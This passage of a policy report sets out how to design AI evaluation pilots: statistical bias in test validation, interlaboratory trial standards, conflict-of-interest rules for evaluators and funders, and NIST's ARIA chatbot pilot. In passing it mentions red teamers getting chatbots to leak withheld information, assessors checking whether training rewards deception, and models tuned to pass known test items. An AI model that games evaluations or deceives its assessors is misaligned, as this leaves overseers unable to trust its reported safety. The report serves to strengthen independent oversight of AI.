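This gives 9 × 9 = 81 for severe cases and healthy people, and 2.85 × 5.67 = 16 for the clinic. On this measure the test looks five times as good in the study as in the clinic, although its sensitivity differs by only 16 points and its specificity by five.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests to find out how much flaws of this kind matter. For each flaw, they compared the odds ratios from studies that had it with those from studies of the same test that did not. They concluded that flawed studies may overstate a test's accuracy, especially if their patients are unrepresentative or the researchers use more than one method to establish who is ill.

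Researchers later repeated the exercise on 487 studies from a separate set of reviews. Comparing severe cases with healthy people multiplied the odds ratio by 4.9 on average, about as much as in the invented example. But only five of the studies had this design, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. A value below 1 would mean that the design made tests look worse. The effect was large for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. It would be rash to apply the 4.9 to any other test, especially an AI evaluation.

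The same researchers had firmer evidence on less extreme choices. Studies that did not enrol eligible patients in the order they arrived had odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had odds ratios half as high as those that chose by symptoms. The researchers suspect that doctors had not referred the most obvious cases, which left the harder ones.

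This work applies most directly to automated judges of AI answers, because even a pilot with a few systems can collect thousands of answers. The table needs no change except that a "severe" case becomes an answer with full instructions for making a weapon, and a "mild" case becomes an answer that only hints at them. The answers that NIST's annotators could not classify evidently came from the middle of the spectrum. An organiser who excludes such answers when checking an automated judge will overestimate how well it works in ordinary use.

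Testing whole systems is harder, because there are fewer of them and often no independent way to establish which ones are dangerous. A doctor may be able to confirm a diagnosis later, for example during surgery. An AI evaluator can be most confident of the right answer after planting the fault, but a planted fault may be more obvious than one that arises by itself. Organisers can reduce this problem by planting both subtle and obvious versions of a fault and reporting the detection rate for each.

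The mix of cases can also change much faster in AI. Suppose a test catches 90% of severe faults and 70% of the rest. If half of the faults in today's systems are severe, it catches 80% overall. Once developers fix all the severe faults, it will catch only 70% of those that remain, even though the test is unchanged. A clinic's patients may also change over the years, but AI developers can study the test and change their systems to pass it.

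### Laboratories that already know the method

The choice of evaluators can mislead organisers as well. Chemists and engineers check a measurement method by sending identical samples to several laboratories and seeing how far the results differ. ISO sets out how to plan such a trial in Part 1 of ISO 5725, its standard on the accuracy of measurement methods. It treats each result as the sum of three parts:

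y = m + B + e

Here m is the average result for the material, B is the laboratory's tendency to get high or low results, and e is random error. In an AI pilot, the evaluators correspond to the laboratories and the submitters' systems correspond to the material.

Clause 6.3.1 of the 1994 edition recommends choosing laboratories at random from all those that use the method, though ISO accepts that organisers may also need to spread them across continents or climates. It warns that volunteers "might not represent a realistic cross-section". ISO also says the group should not consist only of laboratories that gained special experience while helping to standardise the method, or only of specialist reference laboratories, whose results would show how well the method works "in expert hands".

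The second edition of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* replaced the 1994 text in July 2023. Clause 6.3 still covers selecting laboratories, but the guidance on how many to recruit is now in Part 2. New documents that cite the warning should use the 2023 wording.

When only experts take part in a trial, an operation can look safer than it is elsewhere. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the operation and low death rates could join. The results were good and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice.

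Something similar could happen with an AI threshold. Suppose that in the earlier test of 100 hacking tasks, with its threshold of 30, random error has a standard deviation of one task. Suppose also that results differ between evaluators, with a standard deviation of one task among those who helped write the test and three among newcomers. The standard deviation of a single result is then √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 tasks for the test's writers and √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 for newcomers. If the results follow a normal distribution, the writers will wrongly put a system that completes 27 tasks on average above the threshold about 2% of the time, and newcomers will do so about 17% of the time. A pilot that used only the test's writers would make such mistakes look rare.

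ISO's advice concerns skill and is not a conflict-of-interest rule. It allows a method's developers to take part as long as others do too. A mixed group is also more informative than developers or newcomers alone. If the developers of an AI evaluation agree with one another and the newcomers do not, the written instructions probably leave out something the developers know.

To measure disagreement between evaluators, organisers need a fair number of them. With p laboratories that each measure the same material n times, ISO's margin of error for the estimated size of the random error, at 95% confidence, is

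A = 1.96 × √(1 ÷ (2p(n − 1)))

With two measurements per laboratory, the margin is 62% for five laboratories and 36% for 15. The margins for the overall spread of results are similar when laboratories differ a lot. ISO notes that 8 to 15 laboratories is a common choice and that using more than 20 brings little improvement.

By this standard ARIA had a single laboratory, NIST itself. Comparing its annotators can show how far people disagree when they work for the same organisers, but not what another organisation would have found. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), which reproduces ISO's 2019 text of Part 2, treats a "laboratory" as a combination of operator, equipment and test site. One organisation can therefore count as several if it has several operators who work independently with their own equipment. An AI institute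 could form two or three teams that do not share notes, which would cost less than recruiting eight organisations, although the teams would still have the same employer and perhaps the same habits.

According to the same text, each laboratory should use the staff who normally do such measurements. This rule would be useful for AI pilots because an organisation may be tempted to send its best people. Contractors should run some of the pilot if they will run the finished test.

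ISO is more lenient about the number of materials. They should fully represent what the method will measure in normal use, and five different ones usually give a wide enough range. Fewer may be enough in the first study of a new method that its developers expect to revise, if further experiments follow. A pilot with five AI systems could still cover too narrow a range, for instance if all five are customer-service chatbots built on similar models.

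Some of ISO 5725 does not fit AI. It covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, so it works reasonably well for the percentage of tasks completed but not for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". It also requires the samples to stay identical until every laboratory has measured them. Developers often update the models they host, so organisers would have to ask submitters to freeze one version for the whole pilot. ISO requires a new trial if the participating laboratories prove to be, or become, unrepresentative of those that use the method, but in AI the systems under test are likely to become unrepresentative before the laboratories do.

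A batch of steel also doesn't change when its manufacturer reads the test method, whereas a developer that has taken part in a pilot can train its next model on similar tasks. Under the rules in Part 2, which deal with a milder version of this problem, organisers may let laboratory staff practise after a long break, but never on the official samples. Organisers of AI evaluations need a similar rule for submitters and a set of tasks that no participant has seen. If a new model refuses 95% of the harmful requests from the pilot but only 80% of fresh ones of the same kind and difficulty, its developer has probably tuned it to the pilot, and the 80% is the better guide to how it will behave in use.

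## Writing conflict-of-interest rules for each role

Organisers who worry that developers will train on the test can usually protect it without excluding them altogether. An organiser can let a company submit a system but bar its staff from writing the test items, scoring the answers, paying the evaluators, voting on the text of the standard or approving the published results. Approval needs its own rule because a company can gain the right to approve results through the contract under which it hands over its model.

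### Why organisers might bar developers

The broadest worry is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Abdu and Jacobs's *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* observes that the companies that create AI also play a large part in designing and marketing AI evaluations, and that the use of evaluations in governance is shifting power over AI policy. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Capture does not require a company to falsify anything. If its chatbot refuses requests for malware but gives poor advice to people in distress, its engineers can sincerely argue that the test should concentrate on malware.

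Advance knowledge of the test is a more concrete problem. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' results on those tasks with their results on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary scores, withholds the solutions to its other private tasks and forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. These precautions would achieve little if a developer's engineer had helped write the tasks. Even without such an engineer, a company that hosts its own model can often log the questions evaluators send it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, because outsiders otherwise have trouble trusting the evaluators' independence or results.

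Evaluators may also soften their findings to keep their access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may later want to test the same company's next model, and the company can decline without giving a reason. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of organisations that evaluate AI, calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. Such protection does much less for an evaluator whom the company never invites back.

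### Why pilots need developers anyway

Frontier developers hold models, records and knowledge that nobody else has. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Only the developer of a closed model can supply these versions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company instead gives evaluators confidential access, to narrow the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own.

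Expertise is scarce too. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists companies' conflicts of interest and the information and skills that evaluations require among the main difficulties in deciding who should develop them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its members' own teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the measures for containing them, while outsiders confirm or supplement that work. Developers have an interest in this arrangement because it leaves them in control of much of the testing. But engineers who have run such tests many times will also know how a test can go wrong in ways a newcomer would miss.

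The reasons to exclude developers mostly concern decisions about the test, and developers can provide most of what the pilot needs from them without making those decisions. Their expertise is harder to separate from those decisions, because an engineer who explains why a task is flawed also influences whether it stays in the test.

### Control and disclosure under AEF-1

Existing rules deal mainly with evaluators. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, sets conditions for their independence and access. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises the AEF-1 clauses that matter most here.

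Under section 2.2, the company that provides the system must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Under section 2.4, they must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist includes questions about specific ones, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. An evaluator who answers yes must disclose this, but the answer does not by itself end the evaluation.

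Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how an evaluator can put these clauses into practice. Transluce goes beyond disclosure by recusing people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, whether directly or through a spouse or dependant. For other conflicts, it may recuse the person or supervise them more closely. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

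The Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter than section 2.2. Its signatories recommend that frontier companies not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, do other significant business with those organisations, or make any payment depend on the findings. These recommendations are not binding.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not give organisers a definition of independence either, although the companies that signed it agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from tighter requirements, but the accord does leave these points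 undefined.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

The checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for a company during the evaluation. It misses someone who left the company last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organisations. METR apparently did tell its readers about the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to the assessment's own disclosures. An organiser can close this gap by adding two questions, one about the past four years and one about current job talks.

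Section 2.2 also applies only to the company whose system is under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaching the section. Bak-Coleman's nearest real example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake under section 2.4. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

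Relatives and donors can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluation organisation, has been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears that a critical report would lose him future evaluations, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of these conflicts. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts seems to cover most of them, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it.

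Five days earlier, Bak-Coleman (2026) had criticised the Forum's twelve members more broadly in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Bak-Coleman objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, those charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. The post borrows a test from METR's own policy, under which a conflict matters if a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman argues that the public may not accept such evaluators as independent, whatever their intentions, but presents no evidence that anyone changed a finding.

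People involved in the Forum responded to that first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and the more detailed criticism followed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, helped to write AEF-1 and had already called it incomplete. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its head, Miles Brundage, describes AEF-1 as an early "bronze standard" and wants a more ambitious and detailed successor.

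Pilot organisers can act on the narrower criticisms immediately. The broader one is harder to turn into a rule, because barring everyone with an indirect link to AI wealth could exclude many of the people who know how to run the evaluation. Publishing those links would at least let readers apply METR's test themselves.

### Cash, free credits and other business

Evaluators can mean different things when they say that AI companies do not fund them. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. AVERI lists no frontier developers among its funders, but it lists several of their non-executive employees and former employees. Transluce's policy allows it to take money from developers, though it received none from them in 2025. That year, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic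 employees, all as unrestricted donations.

Free use of models complicates all three cases. METR uses a significant amount of it, Transluce allows it with disclosure, and five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered it to AVERI. Suppose an evaluator spends $300,000 on staff and receives free credits for model use that would otherwise cost $100,000. If the developers withdraw the credits before testing begins, the evaluator needs a third more cash. A rule that bans only cash payments from developers leaves them with this leverage. An organiser can remove most of it by collecting all the credits before testing starts, on terms that prevent developers from taking them back.

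Taking money from a company need not disqualify an evaluator from assessing it. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it never accepts money that depends on the results, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. A fixed fee paid in advance gives an evaluator little reason to favor the company in that assessment, although the evaluator may still do so in the hope of another fee.

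An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 18 September 2026, the day the Forum published its letter. Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition about other significant business. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

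Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. If five companies contribute equally, one that dislikes a report can withdraw only a fifth of the money. Pooling does not protect against interests that all five share, such as a preference for a lenient threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would also accredit evaluators, because companies currently either test their own systems or select the outsiders who do. Pilot organisers can choose the evaluators themselves, so they don't need a new institution to keep companies from selecting them.

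### Experts who may speak but not vote

In medicine, the same job can give someone both expertise and a conflict of interest. Under the 2025 procedures of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, as Bak-Coleman describes them, an expert with a relevant tie to a company can discuss a treatment recommendation but cannot vote on it. The tie counts even if the company only makes a competing product. A similar rule for an AI pilot would apply to an engineer from a competitor of the company being tested, whom section 2.2 of AEF-1 does not cover.

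Suppose a panel of 12 must decide whether to raise the threshold in the test of 100 hacking tasks from 30 to 50. Four members work for developers and favour the change. Of the other eight, three favour it and five oppose it. If everyone votes, the change passes by seven to five. If the developers' employees can speak but not vote, it fails by five to three. It passes by the same margin if they persuade two opponents.

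Under this rule, members with a conflict of interest cannot vote but can still persuade those who do, which is desirable if their arguments are good. The rule works less well when only the developers' employees understand the evidence, because the voters then cannot check those employees' claims. An organiser can ask for the arguments in writing and pay an independent specialist to answer them. In a small panel, it may also help if the conflicted members leave before the others decide.

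The Coalition for Health AI is a US group that includes health systems and technology companies. Its 2024 draft certification framework would have required laboratories that test health AI to disclose conflicts of interest with the models' developers.

### Procurement rules against holding two roles

Governments have a similar problem when a company that helps to plan a purchase also wants to sell them the product. Under the long-standing text of section 9.505-2 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor that writes complete specifications for an existing product generally cannot supply that product in the purchase that follows. The regulation exempts companies that did the development work, on the grounds that governments normally choose the most advanced firms for such work, so their head start is unavoidable. Section 9.505-3 allows a contractor to evaluate its own or a competitor's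 offer only with safeguards for objectivity. The US government began to rewrite the regulation in 2025, so organisers who borrow from it should check the current wording.

Article 41 of the European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement applies when a company has helped to prepare a purchase and then bids for the contract. The buyer must prevent unfair advantage, for instance by giving the other bidders the same information. It may exclude the company only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and only after letting the company show that its earlier involvement does not harm fair competition. Article 58 also lets a buyer treat a bidder as unqualified if the bidder has conflicting interests that could impair its work.

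That second provision suits testing contracts, because an evaluator's main qualification is sound judgement. The directive binds public buyers in the member states, while EU institutions, including the European AI Office, follow comparable rules in their own Financial Regulation. The AI Office has a contract with METR for help assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to test the riskiest general-purpose models.

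If organisers applied the American rule on specifications to a pilot, a frontier developer that wrote the test could not submit its own system. The organisers would then have to decide whether they needed the developer's test writers or its model more. The European approach would often let them keep both, for example by giving every submitter the same sample tasks and instructions. However, treating bidders equally does not ensure a sound test. If every submitter received all the scored tasks in advance, nobody would have an unfair advantage, but the results would be worthless.

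### Who can change or delay the report

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published in September 2026 for outside assessors. OpenAI wants them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Each safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. They would also try to bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work according to their expertise.

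The same principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and allow them to request redactions. Both can be justified. If an assessor finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, publishing it before the developer fixes it could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. But developers could effectively veto publication if the delay has no deadline or the right to redact has no limits.

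Other arrangements set clearer limits. SecureBio lets developers read its reports in advance and identify confidential business information, but not hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. It also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators can publish their conclusions about Anthropic without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

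A company can also limit a report by limiting what the evaluators see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, normally a wait before someone moves between an evaluator and the company. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism from safety researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators who are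 free to publish should therefore also publish what they asked to see and did not get.

### Whether these rules keep frontier developers out

None of these rules, as written, stops a developer from submitting a system merely because it is a developer.

| Rule | What it restricts | Can a developer still submit a system? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, section 2.2 | Control of the evaluator by the company under test | Yes |
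| AEF-1, section 2.4 | Undisclosed conflicts among evaluators | Yes |
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | Ownership of evaluators, other significant business with them, payment that depends on findings, and broad redaction | Yes, and the letter urges every frontier company to take part |
| Heart Association and College of Cardiology procedures | Votes by conflicted experts | Yes, if a pilot copied the rule |
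| US rule on specifications | Supplying a product after specifying it | Yes, unless it wrote the test |
| EU rule on earlier involvement | Unfair advantage from helping to prepare a purchase | Usually, even if it helped to write the test |

Recent practice also indicates that rules on evaluators' independence are compatible with participation by two of the most capable developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum's letter lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1, and by November 2026 each company had arranged for at least two of the three to evaluate its models. But the companies chose their own evaluators and agreed the terms, so they might be less willing to join a pilot in which somebody else does both. Published rules also don't show how organisers draw up their invitation lists, and an organiser could leave a developer out over a conflict of interest without citing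 any rule.

Strict rules could also put off developers, who may decline to join if they cannot vote on the threshold or hold back a damaging report. In the earlier example, two of the ten systems are faulty. If a strict publication rule cut each of their developers' chance of volunteering from 40% to 20%, the organisers' chance of finding the fault would fall from 36% to 19%. Organisers can check for this by asking companies that decline which condition they objected to, and recording the answers.

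As written, conflict-of-interest rules bar developers from serving as evaluators or voters, and they limit what developers can do as funders or reviewers of a report. If a pilot includes no frontier systems, there must be another reason, such as a broader ban, a technical requirement or a developer's refusal.

### Rules for an imaginary pilot

Suppose a standards body pilots the test of 100 hacking tasks and plans to use the results to set a threshold. Company A, a frontier developer, submits a model. A smaller developer also takes part, as does a bank that uses company A's model in its own product. The organisers have six evaluators and a panel of 12 that will vote on the threshold.

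| Role | What company A may do | What company A may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a system | Provide a model, its logs and technical explanations | Change the model during the pilot |
| Writing test items | Report faults in 20 sample tasks | See, write or remove any of the 100 scored tasks |
| Scoring | Challenge a score in writing | Score its own system or anyone else's |
| Funding | Pay into a common fund and provide credits in advance | Attach conditions or take the credits back |
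| Voting on the text | Explain its views on the threshold to the panel | Vote on the threshold |
| Approving publication | Request redactions within 30 days, on grounds listed in the contract | Veto the report or remove poor results |

If company A hosts the model itself, the ban on seeing the scored tasks needs technical safeguards as well as a signed agreement. Otherwise, the company's engineers could read all 100 tasks on the first day of testing. The organisers could require company A to switch off logging for the evaluators' account, or they could run the model themselves on a computer they control.

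The bank should not vote on the threshold either. If company A's model scores above the threshold, the bank may have to pay for extra safeguards or change supplier. It has no stake in the scores of the smaller developer's model, but a single threshold applies to both.

An evaluator who left company A 20 months ago is a harder case. Under a four-year limit like that of *PNAS*, this person could not score company A's model or the bank's product, which runs on that model. If the organisers extend recusal to competitors, the evaluator could not score the smaller developer's model either and would have nothing left to score. If three of the six evaluators were in this position, the other three would have twice as much work. The organisers could instead let former employees score answers without knowing which system produced them, and have someone with no ties score the same answers independently.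 Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether former employees were more lenient.

Company A may object to some of these terms. The organisers could reasonably give it 60 days instead of 30 to fix a dangerous flaw, because the results would still be published. If it insists on voting, they would do better to run the pilot without its model than to give it a vote, and to record that the test remains untried on a frontier system. In a research pilot that sets no threshold, they could drop the voting rule and let company A's engineers comment on more of the tasks, provided the organisers write new tasks before anyone uses the test to judge a product.

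## Recruiting by open call: what NIST's records show

NIST recruited participants for its ARIA pilot by open call rather than approaching particular companies. It announced in May 2024 that, as a neutral party, it does not choose which systems to test and tests only what their owners submit. Anyone with a suitable system who could follow the rules was welcome. An open call spares organisers the suspicion of favouritism, but it limits them to whoever volunteers. Five organisations took part, with seven applications.

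### The terms of entry

An entrant needed a chatbot that accepted messages of at least 512 characters. The chatbot could adapt to a user during a conversation, but it had to start every conversation in the same state. Software had to produce all its replies without help from the company's staff. Schwartz and colleagues allowed any underlying technology.

Most chatbot developers could probably have met these conditions easily. The other requirements took more work. Entrants had to tune their applications to NIST's scenarios, connect them to NIST's test software, sign a contract, and describe their base model, data, safeguards, earlier testing and computing equipment. A slide in NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* read "Small lift, big benefit", but registration was open only from 15 to 30 August 2024, and testing was due to start on 2 September. Teams could begin earlier because *Draft NIST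 Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had already described the scenarios. However, that draft did not yet include the schedule or the technical details of the connection. A large company that needed several departments to approve the contract could have run out of time.

Under NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, each company ran its application on its own servers and gave NIST a way to log in. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but NIST could keep using any of the application's replies it had already collected, even if the company left because it disliked its early results. Each company also had to agree not to present its participation as a government endorsement.

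Under the agreement, companies could record the test conversations, and NIST had only the access to their systems that the tests needed. NIST therefore had to trust each company not to change its application during testing. NIST's software could request an application's version, but each company decided what the response contained.

### TV spoilers in place of dangerous information

NIST did not want to test with real private data, so it designed three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious risks.

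| Scenario | What the application had to do | Risk it stood for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Easier access to private, proprietary or dangerous information | Revealing who dies |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits the user's diet | Worse performance for some groups of users | Offering a nut recipe to someone with a nut allergy |
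| Pathfinder | Answer questions about travel | Confident false statements | Recommending a train from San Diego to Honolulu |

A spoiler is a convenient substitute because evaluators can test whether a chatbot keeps a secret without putting anyone in danger. NIST had not yet shown that success with spoilers predicts success with real secrets, though Schwartz and colleagues planned in their design document to establish this in each round of the evaluation. One reason for doubt is that developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but few are likely to have trained them to hide the ending of a sitcom, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other. Revealing a spoiler also takes hardly any skill, so a chatbot that gives away every ending may be far too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

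The Meal Planner scenario had a more obvious limitation. In the June draft, it represented the risk of worse performance for certain groups or for languages other than English. But the whole pilot was to be in English, so it could not have shown whether a chatbot gives worse dietary advice in Spanish, no matter who took part. The August plan left languages out of its description of this risk.

### Testing by script, by attack and by ordinary use

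In model testing, the first of ARIA's three kinds of testing, NIST sent scripted prompts to check that the application could do its job and obey its rules. NIST lists 16 prompts: three about the series *Friends*; eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for burgers "the more raw, the better"; and five about a trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore.

NIST kept this part short because it assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly and had them nearly ready for release. That assumption could have caused a problem similar to enrolling only clear cases in a medical study, because the pilot could not show how well the method handles a badly made application unless a developer submitted one.

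Red teamers succeeded if they got an application to reveal something it should have withheld or to withhold something harmless. Field testers used the applications normally and then filled in a questionnaire. The test software hid which application they were using, so a famous brand could not sway them.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Branching Out* that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers took part. NIST had planned to recruit the field testers from volunteers in the federal government. If it did, the field testers were as unrepresentative as any group of volunteer companies, since government employees may write clearer questions than the public or be more forgiving of a government project.

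The first round had 964 judgements about risk. NIST's annotators found a violation of the application's rules in 185 and no violation in 445, and could not decide in 111. In the other 223, they never reached the question because of how they had answered an earlier one. NIST also reports a smaller set of "calibrated" judgements, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. "Calibrated" probably refers to the review described in the design document, where annotators discuss their disagreements and try to reach consensus.

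Violations make up 29% of the first-round judgements that gave a definite answer and 18% of the calibrated ones. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because both appear to include conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause one, and some of the violations may have been cases of too much caution. Each judgement concerns one conversation, so the calibrated set covers at most 267 of the 508 conversations that the annotators labelled.

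The totals could also hide large differences between applications. If the 267 judgements were spread evenly over the seven applications, each would have about 38. A single application that broke its rules every time could then account for about 38 of the 49 violations, leaving only about 11 among the other six.

### What the example scores allow a reader to compare

NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Its report gives example scores for three applications, and Greenberg and colleagues describe the kind of model each application used.

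| | Application A | Application B | Application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
| Underlying model | Proprietary | Open-source | Fine-tuned open-source |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparisons across the columns of this table "are not meaningful", because each column has a different application and a different task. The table therefore can't show whether proprietary models are safer. Application C scored 3.42 points worse than application A, but the entire difference could be due either to the applications or to planning meals being harder than planning trips. If application A had also planned meals, readers could begin to separate these two explanations.

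The pilot allowed some fairer comparisons. With seven applications and three scenarios, at least one scenario must have had three or more applications doing the same task. But the scores had no margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues chose the format of the three examples partly to prevent anyone from ranking the models.

The overall score is the worst of the three scores above it. If NIST had used the average instead, the applications would have scored 1.99, 3.38 and 4.16, and the gap between A and C would have shrunk from 3.4 points to 2.2. Application C has the worst overall score only because of model testing, since Application B did worse than C in both kinds of testing that involved people.

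C's high score in model testing is based on small samples. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may poorly imitate how people plan meals. If the script is the problem, the fault is in the test rather than the application, which is more useful to learn during a pilot.

Small changes in people's answers could also have altered the results. Field testers rated qualities such as helpfulness on a seven-point scale, on which one step equals 1.67 points out of 10. Application B got a middling 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. If the typical answer to each of those questions had been one step better, its overall score would have improved from 4.29 to 3.55.

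Comparing the scores one application at a time is safer. The field testers saw less risk than the annotators did in applications A (1.67 against 3.06) and C (2.03 against 3.56), but more in application B (5.00 against 3.58). Because the two groups answered different questions, we can't tell from these scores which group was right. The scores do suggest that a test using only annotators would miss some of what bothers users.

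Annotators judged how much superfluous information each application gave, and the three scores in field testing were almost identical, at 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. The applications may have given similar amounts, or the scores may reflect the annotators more than the applications, since only two people worked on that category. Organisers who keep only questions that separate applications would drop this one, even if giving superfluous information is a real fault that all three share.

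### What the participants could have influenced

ARIA did not test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The dates of NIST's decisions help to show whether this gap was due to who took part, or would have remained if five different organisations had joined.

| Decision | When NIST made it | Could the participants' systems have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| To use language models and the three scenarios | By 21 May 2024, 12 weeks before registration opened | No |
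| How to word the risks behind the scenarios | By 16 August 2024, a day after registration opened | Very unlikely |
| Which questions to count towards validity and reliability | After testing | Yes |
| To publish scores for one quality out of the four planned | After December 2024 | Yes |

A different group would have faced the same three scenarios, so the participants' systems did not cause the lack of cyber and weapons tests. A company that later joined might have advised NIST before May 2024, but NIST described ARIA at the time as an internal effort. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, has since told GovCIO Media & Research that the team picked impacts that could arise in many sectors. He said it focused on language models because of an immediate need to understand the many contexts in which businesses and the public sector may use them.

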